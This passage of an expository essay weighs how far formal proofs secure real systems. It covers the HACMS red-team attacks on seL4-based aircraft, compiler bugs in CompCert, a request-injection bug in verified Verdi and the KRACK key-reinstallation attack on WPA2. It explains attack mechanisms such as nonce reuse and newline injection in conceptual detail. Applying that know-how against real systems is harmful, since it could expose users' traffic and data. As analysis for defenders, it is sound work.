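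For the first phase, the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, much of it in Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors. They also added checks to discard malformed messages and messages from unauthorised senders. The red team had another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in by radio. The quadcopter did not yet run seL4, so the kernel played no part in this result. It was added in the summer of 2015, according to a timeline in *SMACCM* by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4.

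Fisher and colleagues write that the researchers had proved the quadcopter's software memory-safe. But *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), Rockwell Collins' final technical report on the project, describes the proof that Ivory always compiles to memory-safe C as work in progress. The compiler had inserted about 2,500 run-time checks for errors such as arithmetic overflow, and the team still hoped to prove that the checks would never fail.

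In the second phase, the researchers gave the quadcopter a second computer, running seL4, for communications and mission planning. One partition contained the security-critical code, and another contained Linux and the camera software. They left the software in the Linux partition unverified because real aircraft will always carry some software that is impractical to rewrite. They divided Little Bird's software in a similar way.

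This time DARPA gave the red team root access to the Linux partition, so they could run any program there with full administrator privileges. After six weeks they still could not break in remotely. More importantly, they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from the partition while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera application, but everything critical to flight kept working.

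Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, adds that the testers took part in design meetings, so they helped improve the aircraft as well as judge it. Their first assessment was one reason Little Bird got a component that checks whether commands come from an authorised ground station. According to Cofer and colleagues, at the end of the project the testers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. They called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack".

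### The demonstration flights

By early 2017 the project was staging attacks to demonstrate the new software. On 9 February, Little Bird was due to fly first with its old software and a virus written by the red team. The virus came from a small computer plugged into the USB socket where the aircraft stored its flight data. This computer identified itself as a keyboard and repeatedly sent commands to fold the camera away, which ruined the mission. With the new software, the virus stayed in the partition that recorded data. Boeing also simulated sabotage by a supplier, altering the camera software to direct the helicopter towards a mountain outside its permitted area. A separate component checked the helicopter's position and speed and made it hover before it left that area.

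In DARPA's more dramatic account, the agency risked the lives of two test pilots while the red team tried to hack the helicopter. In the Rockwell Collins account, the attacks were planned in advance and a safety pilot could override the computers at any time. The technical report seems the better guide, since it gives the plan for each flight and explains how each attack worked. It describes a demonstration of two known attacks, which is much weaker evidence than six weeks in which the testers could try whatever they liked.

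In April 2017 the team flew the quadcopter twice in Virginia. The first flight used a version with a flaw in the separation between Linux and the rest of the system. The attackers entered through the unprotected Wi-Fi link that carried the video, read memory outside the Linux partition and overwrote the encryption keys. The legitimate ground station lost contact, and the attackers sent it a picture of a skull in place of the video. They then landed the aircraft in "hostile territory". On the second flight, with the verified software, the attackers tried the same attack and saw only blank memory. They then started a program that copied itself until Linux crashed. The operator restarted Linux over the secure link within seconds and brought the aircraft home.

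The quadcopter appeared again in August 2021 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, where DARPA invited anyone to attack it. Nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, and participants could do what they liked to the camera software. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, announced that the kernel had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". The result is hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried, how skilled they were and how long they spent. A weekend of attempts by convention attendees is a weaker test than the red team's six weeks with root access.

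DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Slides from Collins Aerospace (2025), Rockwell Collins's successor, compare a flight result on seL4 with the expected one and list stronger isolation among the kernel's benefits. A match would show that existing software still works on seL4, but it would not test the isolation against an attacker.

### What the proof added to the architecture

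Cofer told reporters in 2017 that his team had proved that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit (McKenna, 2017, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*). The final technical report doesn't support a claim that broad, especially for the helicopter.

Little Bird's mission computer had an Intel Core i7 processor, and seL4 used its virtualisation features to run Linux. When the programme ended, the project's proof for 64-bit Intel processors was complete only down to the detailed design, and the part linking the design to the C code still relied on unproved assumptions. About half the kernel's code differed between the Arm and Intel versions, so the team could not simply transfer the Arm result. Little Bird's flight-control computer ran VxWorks, a commercial system without a comparable proof, which the builders accepted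 because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. The proof covered more of the quadcopter's kernel, since by the end of the project the team had proved functional correctness down to the C code for Arm with virtualisation. On both platforms, the verification left out the hardware unit that limits which memory devices can access directly.

The red team failed to escape from a partition on a helicopter whose kernel had no finished code proof. The obvious explanation is the architecture. The old Little Bird software had no internal barriers, so a virus in the data recorder could send commands to the camera. Almost any working partition would have stopped that virus, even without a proof. Command authentication, the memory-safe language and the position check also provided much of the protection, and engineers can adopt all of them without verifying a kernel.

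But the April demonstration suggests that architecture alone is not enough. The version that the attackers hijacked also kept Linux in a virtual machine, but a single flaw in the partition was enough to give them the keys. Proof gives engineers a reason to believe that the partition has no such flaw, whatever the program inside it does. It also lets them leave the camera software as it is, because their case for the aircraft's safety no longer depends on that software behaving correctly.

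How much the verified kernel adds over a good unverified one is an open question. Answering it would require building the same partitions on a well-tested commercial system and giving the same red team the same six weeks and root access. The published accounts of HACMS describe no such trial. Without one, the programme shows only that an aircraft with strong partitions is much harder to take over than one with none, which few engineers would have doubted.

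The red team's failure is still some evidence of the aircraft's security. Each tester had six weeks, or about 240 working hours, which is close to the 257 hours that Karger and Schell reported for all their Multics break-ins. The HACMS testers also had a better starting position and full documentation, so they would very likely have found any flaws as easy to find as those in Multics. But we can't calculate from a failed break-in how likely the next team is to fail.

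DARPA nevertheless writes that "to this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked." Schell had warned in 1979 against treating a clean record as evidence of security. The last HACMS demonstration took place nine months before Spectre became public. Processors like those in both aircraft turned out to be vulnerable to Spectre, and an attacker who can run programs in a neighbouring partition has the kind of access such attacks need. Nobody has shown that Spectre would have exposed the quadcopter's keys, but the red team had no public account of the technique, and the confidentiality proof does not cover it.

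## CompCert and three distributed systems searched for bugs after verification

The seL4 team dealt with the risk of a faulty compiler by proving, for some processors, that the compiled kernel matches its C source. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues instead proved a compiler, CompCert, correct, so that the result carries over to every program it compiles. Other researchers later spent years looking for bugs in CompCert and months looking for them in three verified distributed systems. The HACMS testers' failure to break into the final aircraft revealed little about where flaws remain in verified software, but these researchers found bugs and recorded where each one was.

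### What CompCert's theorem covers

CompCert translates most of the C language into assembly code, a readable form of machine code. Its theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour: whether the program finishes, crashes or runs forever, and what input and output it performs. AbsInt, which sells the commercial version, gives the exact theorem in *The structure of CompCert*. If the compiler turns source code *S* into compiled code *T* without reporting an error, every observable behaviour of *T* is either one that *S* allows or an improvement on one, in which something more definite replaces undefined behaviour.

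Undefined behaviour is the C standard's term for what follows an illegal operation, such as writing outside an array. The compiler may then produce code that does anything. If the source has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program behaves as the source does, a property called semantic preservation.

AbsInt illustrates the exception with a program that declares an array of two entries and then writes a 1 to a nonexistent third. The write may land in unused space, and the program then ends normally. It may overwrite the return address, so that execution continues at address 1 with unpredictable results. Or the compiler may delete the write, because nothing reads the array afterwards. All three outcomes satisfy the theorem. CompCert therefore does not protect against buffer overflows in the source, and its users need another tool to show that there are none.

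The compiler works in 20 passes, each of which rewrites the program in a slightly different form. For each of the middle passes, Leroy's team proved that the program coming out can do only what the program going in allowed, much as the seL4 team did for its three descriptions of the kernel. Chaining these results gives the theorem. According to AbsInt, the proof is 100,000 lines long and took six person-years.

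The theorem covers the translation from a structured version of the source, with types attached, to an abstract list of assembly instructions. Most of the work that produces the structured version is unverified, although the parser has a separate proof that it follows the grammar of C. After the translation, unverified code prints the instructions as text, and an ordinary assembler and linker then turn the text into an executable.

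### Testing compilers against each other

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe three years of fuzzing compilers at the University of Utah. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. The team had no independent way of knowing what each program should print, so they used differential testing. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output, which was a checksum of the program's global variables. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the rest, that compiler had almost certainly mistranslated the program. Such a mistranslation, which Yang and colleagues call a wrong-code error, is more dangerous than a compiler crash because the programmer usually gets no warning.

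The method works only if each test program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. A program that depended on any of these could print different numbers under two correct compilers. Csmith therefore tracks what each pointer might point to and which variables each expression reads and writes, and it discards any new code that could introduce such behaviour. It also adds checks against arithmetic overflow. Differential testing would miss an error that every compiler made in the same way, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

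They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Each of the five commercial compilers both crashed and produced wrong code within a few hours of testing. Nine of LLVM's wrong-code bugs and two of GCC's appeared even with optimisation switched off, which programmers sometimes do to avoid compiler bugs.

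### The bugs in CompCert

The team also put a lot of effort into CompCert. The first silent wrong-code error they found there was in the way version 1.6 translated this function for PowerPC processors:

`int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

The operator `&&` ("and") gives 1 if both sides are non-zero and 0 otherwise, so `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. In C this result is a signed integer, whatever the type of `x`. Since −1 is less than both 0 and 1, the function should always return 1, but CompCert's version returned 0. Treating the numbers as unsigned gives that answer, because −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295, which is larger than 1.

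The mistake and five others like it were in the unverified front end. The proved passes faithfully translated a program that already contained the error, so the theorem still held. Partly in response to these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's conversions between integer types.

Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. To make room for a function's local variables, the compiler emits an instruction that moves a pointer by a fixed distance. The instruction has 16 bits for this distance, enough for values from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert produced one with −44,432. The model didn't include this limit because the developers assumed that the assembler would catch out-of-range values. The assembler did catch it, so compilation failed instead of producing a faulty program.

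Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong-code errors in the development version of CompCert, the only compiler they tested with that record. All the others had bugs in the stages that optimise a program, and CompCert's proof covers its own versions of those stages.

The rule of three applies better to this record than to attackers, because a random generator produced the tests. A long clean run supports a very low failure rate on programs like Csmith's. But those programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion or dynamic memory, so the run is no evidence about how CompCert handles those features. Unverified compilers can also do well on this test. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, the rate of wrong-code errors was 0.0054% for GCC 4.5.0 and 0.0002% for LLVM 2.8. LLVM reached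 that rate after its developers had fixed dozens of wrong-code bugs found by Csmith, whereas Csmith found none in CompCert's optimisations.

### Where errors can still enter

Eleven years later, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined the unproven assumptions behind CompCert's guarantee. They began with Coq, the proof assistant that checks the theorem, in which people have found about one critical bug a year. CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in Coq's own language. Another tool translates that code into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler builds the final program. An error in any of these steps could undermine the guarantee, but Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that had made CompCert miscompile anything.

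The formal account of C must also match what programmers understand by C. In one test program, a global array `t` had three entries and a local array `t` had four. CompCert used the global array to compute the size of `t` and returned 3, though the standard requires 4. Gernot Heiser has cited a related concern as a reason not to rely on CompCert to compile seL4. The two projects use different logics, and he cannot be certain that they make the same assumptions about C.

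Most of the bugs were in the final stage of compilation, which expands and prints assembly instructions. CompCert printed the operands in the wrong order for some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third. A variant of CompCert printed "and" instead of "nand", the opposite operation. The worst bug involved a built-in operation for copying a block of memory. The unverified code that expanded it into real instructions incorrectly checked whether two of its registers were the same. On four kinds of processor, this produced an incorrect program that compiled, assembled and linked without error messages.

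Another group of errors caused no harm at the time. Some operations overwrote a register that the formal description listed as unchanged. CompCert never kept anything important in that register, so its output was correct. But on two kinds of processor, adding a common optimisation that leaves a function's return address there would have made the compiler produce wrong code, even though all the proofs would still have succeeded.

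Monniaux and Boulmé also list the assembler, the linker and any code from other compilers that a program calls. For PowerPC, AbsInt sells a tool that checks the finished program against CompCert's list of instructions. CompCert's model of C assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, so an optimisation that has been proved correct could in theory delete a programmer's check for failure, though Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that did.

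None of the problems they found was in the verified parts. They observe that academics often focus on Coq's axioms and the translation into OCaml, where nobody had found a bug that affected CompCert, while the real bugs were in dull printing code that lacked systematic tests. The point about axioms needs a small qualification, because according to Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Kang and colleagues had identified an axiom in CompCert that did not hold in practice and could lead to a program that computed an unexpected result.

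Release notes show that similar errors recurred. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017) lists an overflow in ARM addresses when functions need a lot of space, much like the PowerPC bugs of 2011. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.3* (2018) reports a fix for wrong code generated for unions with several bit fields, which are values packed into part of a machine word. Csmith could not have found that bug in 2011 because it generated no unions. CompCert handled bit fields in an unverified step at the time, but AbsInt's *CompCert changelog* now describes their handling as formally verified.

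AbsInt's *CompCert 3.5* (2019) reports two errors in the processor models. The compiler's output was right in both cases, but the developers had "proved [it] correct against the wrong specification". CompCert's notes for version 3.11 (2022) list a fix for another modelling error, this time for RISC-V processors. Front-end bugs continue too. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* (February 2026) reports fixes to the translation of switch statements and to some arithmetic that the compiler does in advance. A month later the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use on an avionics computer for ATR aircraft. It said this was the first time the use of a compiler had counted towards certifying critical avionics software.

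### Accidents and attacks

All this work on CompCert looked for accidental errors. Csmith generates random programs, but an attacker who contributes source code to a project can choose a construct that the compiler mistranslates. The code would look harmless to a reviewer because the flaw would exist only in the compiled program. Monniaux and Boulmé assume that CompCert's developers are honest. They show that anyone who switches off one of Coq's checks can prove a falsehood in a few lines, although a companion tool lists disabled checks.

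A compiler can also weaken security without making any error. Suppose a program overwrites a secret key with zeros once it no longer needs the key. Nothing reads the zeros, so an optimiser may delete the write, as with the unused array in AbsInt's example. The program's output stays the same, but the key remains in memory, where an attacker could find it. Semantic preservation allows the deletion because the contents of ordinary memory are not part of a program's observable behaviour. Böhme cites work by D'Silva and colleagues, who found several optimisations that provably preserve a program's meaning but can leak information, remove security code or create side channels.

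### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers, so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement, because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. IronFleet and Verdi contain verified implementations of protocols that make a group of servers behave like one. Chapar is a verified data store with a weaker guarantee, under which anyone who can see a reply can also see the message that prompted it.

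The researchers read each system's code, specification and documentation and looked for assumptions that might be false, much as in the flaw hypothesis method. They tested their guesses with a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted writes to disk. When they found a bug in one system, or knew of one in an unverified system, they checked the other verified systems for it. They did not search the operating system, the hardware or the core of the proof checkers.

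Researchers found 16 bugs when they examined the three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Eleven were in the interface code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, eight of them in Verdi and three in Chapar. Nine of these 11 could make servers crash or hang. Of the other five bugs, three were in IronFleet's verification tools and two were in specifications, one for IronFleet and one for Chapar.

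One bug that Fonseca and colleagues found in Verdi would have been useful to an attacker, although they weren't trying to break in. The interface code sent each request to the server as text, with spaces between its parts and a line break at the end. It did not check whether the client's data contained those characters. The researchers stored `value1`, `value2` and `value3` under the names `key1`, `key2` and `key3`. They then requested an entry whose name consisted of `key1`, a line break and the text of a second request, for `key2`. The server carried out two requests and sent two replies. The client expected only one, so it accepted `value1` and left `value2` unread. When it next asked for `key1`, it received `value2`, and each later request received the reply to the one before it.

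The verified code had correctly handled the two well-formed requests it received. But if an application let strangers choose the names under which it stored their data, a stranger could put a command in a name and overwrite someone else's data. Sending each item's length before the item would fix the bug, because no character would then have a special meaning.

A bug in IronFleet's tools could make them accept any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. The tool that ran the verification stopped reading the report at the line that gave the number of errors. If the prover crashed, that line could still show no errors, and the crash message came after it. IronFleet's own package included incompatible libraries that caused such a crash, so a developer could have built an unproved program and believed it was verified.

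Fonseca and colleagues count one of Verdi's crashes as an interface bug, but it is hard to classify. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the other had missed. The recovering server could then crash the others in turn and bring down the whole system. Coq had generated the failing function from verified code, but the theorem did not cover memory use, so the crash did not contradict it.

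The researchers searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols, and found none. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, leaving out minor problems. Each system had at least one protocol bug, and together they had 12. The researchers warn against comparing total numbers of bugs, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But even in the unverified systems, protocol bugs were only about 2% of the 555 in the sample, while code for storing data accounted for 230 and management tools for 160.

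The study explains this pattern well. A single mistake is enough to cause a bug in unverified code, but a bug can survive in verified code only if the developers also make a mistake in the specification or the tools that hides it. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and the researchers found no interface bugs in it. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers left out operating systems and proof checkers, which partly determined where the bugs turned up. MIT CSAIL's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that FSCQ, a verified file system, had similar bugs in its interface code.

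### Attack, enlarge the model and prove again

Both groups of researchers recommend thoroughly testing the unproved parts, because that is where the bugs are. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that does this and also checks that the verifier rejects false claims. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it with those bugs in mind, so this doesn't show how well it would find new ones. Monniaux and Boulmé also recommend moving complicated decisions, such as how to copy a block of memory, into verified code, leaving only simple pieces for testers to check one by one.

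Böhme turns this advice into a procedure. Engineers first prove that a system has certain properties under certain assumptions, and then attack the real system. If an attack succeeds, they change the properties, the assumptions or the proof tools until the formal model also shows the failure. They repair the system only after that, then prove it correct again and attack it again. In Verdi's case, they would add the text format to the model and require the server to recover exactly the request that the client sent. The proof would fail because of the line break until they added lengths to the format.

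De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program proofs lack the scrutiny by colleagues that makes mathematicians trust a theorem. Böhme thinks repeated attacks can take the place of that scrutiny. In this cycle of attack and repair, each repair covers every input in the model and later versions of the software have to satisfy the same proof, unlike in Schell's "penetrate and patch".

CompCert's developers already worked this way when they extended the proof to integer conversions and bit fields. But addresses too large for their instructions turned up on PowerPC, then on ARM processors, and also in CakeML, another verified compiler. Böhme advises revising the method to catch the most general version of each flaw, which here would mean checking that every address fits its instruction on every processor. The procedure ends when attackers can find nothing more, so its result still depends on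 how good the attackers are. Böhme has not tried the procedure on a real system, and leaves it to other researchers to find a systematic way to work out from a successful attack what the model should have included.

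## The WPA2 handshake, proved secure in 2005 and attacked in 2017

Wi-Fi security has been through something like Böhme's cycle of proof, attack and new proof, although nobody planned it and it took 15 years. Most Wi-Fi networks were using the WPA2 protocol in 2017, when an attack broke its encryption. Researchers had published a proof about the central part of WPA2 in 2005, and the properties they had proved still held after the attack.

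### Four messages and a packet number

When a laptop joins a home network, it and the router both hold a master key derived from the Wi-Fi password. They use it to agree on a fresh session key in an exchange known as the four-way handshake. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe it as follows. The router first sends the laptop a random number. The laptop picks a random number of its own and computes

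session key = KDF(master key, router's number, laptop's number)

where KDF is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the master key. It sends its number to the router with a short code that only a holder of the session key could produce. The router computes the same session key, checks the code and replies with a third message. This has a code of its own and contains an encrypted group key, which protects broadcasts to every device on the network. The laptop checks the message, installs both keys, which makes them ready for use, and sends a fourth message to confirm. The router then installs the session key too.

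From then on, the sender encrypts each packet with a keystream, a string of random-looking bits that it computes from the session key and a packet number. The number starts at 0 and goes up by one with every packet. To encrypt a packet *p*, the device combines it with the keystream *k* by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the device uses the same key and number for two packets, the keystream is the same both times, and an eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets gets

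(*p*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

XORing two packets encrypted with the same keystream cancels the keystream out, so anyone who can guess the contents of one packet, which is often easy, can work out the other. The keystream depends on the key and on a number that cryptographers call a nonce, because it must be used only once with a given key.

### What the 2005 proof covered

WPA2 is based on 802.11i, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) used a logic that lets researchers prove properties of each part of a protocol separately and then combine the results. According to Stanford Security Lab's *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)*, they proved that 802.11i provides authentication, meaning that each side is right about whom it is talking to, and keeps the keys secret. The proof allowed for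 an attacker who tampers with messages and replays old ones. *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i* reached a similar conclusion about the handshake in a different framework. Other researchers had proved that WPA2's main encryption method was secure as long as no packet number was repeated under the same key.

The 2005 proof was not formal verification in the strict sense, because no computer had checked it. Cremers and colleagues describe it as a set of proof sketches. John Mitchell, who co-wrote the proof, wanted "proofs of some kind" for all the major network protocols, but in a talk he listed "Full formal proofs in this decade" as a non-goal (Mitchell, 2009). Formal work had already improved Wi-Fi, however. According to *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the verification company Galois, He and Mitchell found a problem in an early version of WPA2,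 which led to a change in the specification.

### A key installed twice

Radio messages often get lost, so the router resends its third message if it receives no confirmation. Under the standard, the laptop responds to the repeat as it did to the original, so it reinstalls the session key it is already using and resets the packet number to 0. Its next packets then reuse old numbers. This can happen by chance on a noisy connection, but an attacker within radio range can also cause it by interfering with the delivery of messages.

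Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced the attack in October 2017 and named it KRACK, for key reinstallation attack. It let an attacker decrypt and replay traffic and, with some of WPA2's encryption options, forge it. The attacker learned neither the password nor the session key and couldn't forge handshake messages, so the secrecy and authentication properties that He and colleagues had proved still held.

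Cremers and colleagues give three reasons why the 2005 model could not have revealed KRACK, each sufficient on its own. The model left out the properties of packet encryption, so it could not represent the harm done by a repeated packet number. Its handshake went from the first message to the last without the steps in the standard that return a client to an earlier state. Its only counter was for the group key, and the proof relied on that counter always increasing, which is not true of devices that follow the standard.

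The cryptographer Matthew Green (2017), in *Falling through the KRACKs*, thought the 2005 proof seemed correct. Machine checking is good at catching steps that do not follow, but here it would probably have confirmed the theorem and left KRACK undiscovered. The proof's model omitted the attack because it did not specify when a device installs a key. Green attributes the oversight to people having studied the handshake and the encryption separately. The encryption proof depended on packet numbers never repeating, and nobody had shown that the handshake guaranteed this.

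Verifying the software would not have helped either, because the flaw was in the standard, and a Wi-Fi client proved functionally correct against that standard would have contained it. Green notes that iOS and Windows avoided this form of the attack because they rejected the repeated message. Linux and Android 6 were the worst affected, apparently because a remark in the standard suggested erasing the session key from memory after installing it. That is normally a sensible precaution, but when the third message arrived again, these devices installed an all-zero key.

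### The repair and the 2020 theorem

The IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the standard, adopted a first official repair that differed slightly from the countermeasures Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed it in *Release the Kraken*. A client can receive a group key in a handshake or in a message that wakes it from a power-saving sleep. The repair did not account for how these two routes interact, so an attacker could still make a client reinstall an old group key. They also found the original weakness in two more handshakes, one for joining networks quickly and one used mainly for streaming to a television. They concluded that key reinstallation was harder to prevent than they had expected and that a formal model of the standard would help.

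Cremers and colleagues built such a model in about a person-year, much of it spent trying to understand the standard, which is over 3,000 pages long. The model's seven state machines describe the steps each device can take in the four-way handshake, the distribution of group keys and sleep mode. The attacker controls the whole network and may know the master keys of some users. If the attacker obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and packet number, the attacker also learns the key in the model. This exaggerates the real damage, so a proof under this rule also covers weaker attackers.

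The team used Tamarin, an automated prover that, when it finishes, gives either a proof of the property or a sequence of steps that violates it. Without the repairs, the KRACK attacks worked in the model. Had the model failed to reproduce these known attacks, it would have offered little assurance about the repairs. Tamarin then proved the protocol secure with two rules added: a client must not reset the packet number of a key it is already using, and it must delete its group key before going to sleep.

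The theorem covers any number of devices and sessions. A session key stays secret unless the attacker has the master key it was derived from, and group keys stay secret if the attacker has no master keys. A laptop and router that complete a handshake agree on the keys and random numbers, and each run on one side matches a single run on the other. The proof has about 70 intermediate and final results, which take around two hours to check. Three of them needed some human guidance.

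Cremers and colleagues set out the limits of their proof. They could not determine whether an attacker could make a client reinstall a group key and then replay old broadcasts. WPA2's design still lets an attacker record a handshake and test password guesses offline. The model also excludes side channels, mistakes in particular products and the rest of the Wi-Fi standard.

### Flaws found outside the model

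Later Wi-Fi flaws have come from these areas. Cremers and colleagues discuss Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips keep encrypting and sending data after a client disconnected. The standard did not call for this, so the theorem still held. In 2021 Vanhoef published FragAttacks, a group of flaws in how Wi-Fi splits large packets and bundles small ones. Some dated back to the original 1997 standard. In 2023 he and other researchers described attacks on the queues in which routers hold packets for sleeping devices.

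Shen, Karim and Bertino (2023), in *Segment-Based Formal Verification of WiFi Fragmentation and Power Save Mode*, observe that earlier formal work had mostly dealt with the handshake and other security mechanisms, while the severe new flaws were in functional parts of Wi-Fi. They extended formal analysis to two of those parts, fragmentation and power save mode. An attacker can exploit ordinary features as well as security features, but anyone building a formal model has to leave some features out.

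WPA3, the successor to WPA2, uses a new handshake called SAE that is meant to prevent offline password guessing. In 2019 Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen showed that some early implementations leaked information about the password through a timing side channel. The standard describes SAE both as an exchange of messages and as a state machine inside each device, and formal work has mostly focused on the exchange. *What a Mesh*, from 2026, models both. The 2005 proof had left out much of the WPA2 state machine, including the step that made KRACK possible.

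### TLS 1.3 and analysis before release

Researchers analysed version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects connections to secure websites, while its designers were still writing it. In 2016 Cremers and other colleagues modelled a draft in Tamarin and found that a proposed way for clients to identify themselves later in a connection would have let an attacker impersonate a client. The designers fixed this by editing the draft before the final standard came out in August 2018. Researchers discovered the WPA2 flaw only after manufacturers had built it into devices all over the world.

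The TLS analyses also missed an attack, called Selfie, which Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019. It applies when two computers use a key that they arranged in advance, instead of the certificates that websites use, and each may act as client or server. An attacker can send a client's messages back to it, so that it completes a handshake with itself and accepts itself as its partner. The attacker does not learn the key, but authentication has failed. Drucker and Gueron traced the problem to an assumption in the existing proofs that did not fit this use of TLS. As with KRACK, the model left out something that real devices could do, though Selfie affects a much less common setting.

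Early formal analysis does not explain the whole difference between TLS 1.3 and WPA2. Cremers and colleagues say that TLS 1.3's design is relatively easy to analyse, whereas WPA2 shares counters among mechanisms that interact unpredictably. Anyone could also read the TLS drafts for free. Green complains that the IEEE wrote its Wi-Fi standard in private meetings and made it hard for outside researchers to obtain. The IEEE's programme of free access began six months after publication, by which time manufacturers had usually built the design into their products.

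### Twelve years of proofs and tests

Galois, which has an interest in defending formal methods, argues that KRACK does not count against the earlier proofs because they were never meant to cover the behaviour it exploits. Like Herley and van Oorschot, it adds that investigators can use a proof to decide where to look next. Its logic is sound, but it also says that the models in those proofs matched the specification as far as anyone knew. Cremers and colleagues later showed that the 2005 model omitted steps that the standard prescribes, so Galois's description of the models was too generous.

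The critics' best point is that people can read too much into a proof. Vanhoef and Piessens worried that a proof might discourage further inspection, and Galois admits that researchers are tempted to write "we have proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something narrower. The title of the 2005 paper describes a correctness proof of 802.11i, and only a reader who went through the model would have learned that it did not cover key installation. KRACK is therefore evidence against trusting a proof because of its title, and against treating two separate proofs as a proof of the whole system.

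Singh, Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues, in *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*, ask whether attacks like KRACK violate the required security properties or show that those properties are insufficient. For KRACK, the answer depends on the model. Secrecy of the session key holds in the 2005 model but fails in the 2020 model without repairs, where repeating a packet number gives the attacker the key.

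Testers also missed the flaw for most of those 12 years. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade, apart from password guessing. Devices that accidentally reinstalled a key kept working normally, so tests for crashes or lost connections would not have revealed the flaw. The industry's certification programme checked that products worked together, and it added a test for KRACK only after the attack was discovered.

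Vanhoef found the flaw by reading code when he was supposed to be finishing another paper. He was double-checking a claim about the OpenBSD operating system when he noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. He guessed that the packet number might reset, and tests on real devices later confirmed it. This is a good example of the flaw hypothesis method, and it found a flaw that the proofs had missed. But the idea didn't come from the gaps in the 2005 proof, although Galois's account of how proofs guide investigators would suggest it did. One discovery also doesn't show that testing is more efficient than proof, since nobody knows how many hours other people had spent examining the same code without asking his question.

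## The libcrux dispute of 2026 over bugs in verified cryptography

Libcrux, a library of cryptographic code from the company Cryspen, comes with machine-checked proofs about the program itself, whereas the 2005 WPA2 proof was not machine-checked and concerned a protocol on paper. In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the firm Symbolic Software, began publishing bugs in libcrux. Most were in code outside the proofs, like the bugs researchers had found in CompCert and the verified distributed systems, but four were in the specifications and proofs. Three of these had survived because Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, and the fourth because the proofs relied on unproved statements.

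### The library and its users

Libcrux includes two algorithms that NIST has standardised to withstand future quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two devices agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs messages so that a recipient can tell who sent them. Cryspen's programmers write both in Rust. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, a language for writing proofs, and F* uses an automatic solver called Z3 for most of the logical work.

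The messaging app Signal uses the ML-KEM code. In *Roughly one in twelve*, bshastry writes that Signal has roughly 40 million daily users and that Microsoft's SymCrypt library also uses libcrux. OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, contains C code extracted from libcrux.

Cryspen's marketing, as quoted in Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, said that the library "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". The description of the ML-KEM package, reproduced in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), was more specific, listing the arithmetic, the conversion of numbers to and from bytes, and the generic code for the high-level algorithms as formally verified. Cryspen's *libcrux library* now claims only that verification eliminates certain bugs from "large sections" of the code.

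### Thirteen vulnerabilities

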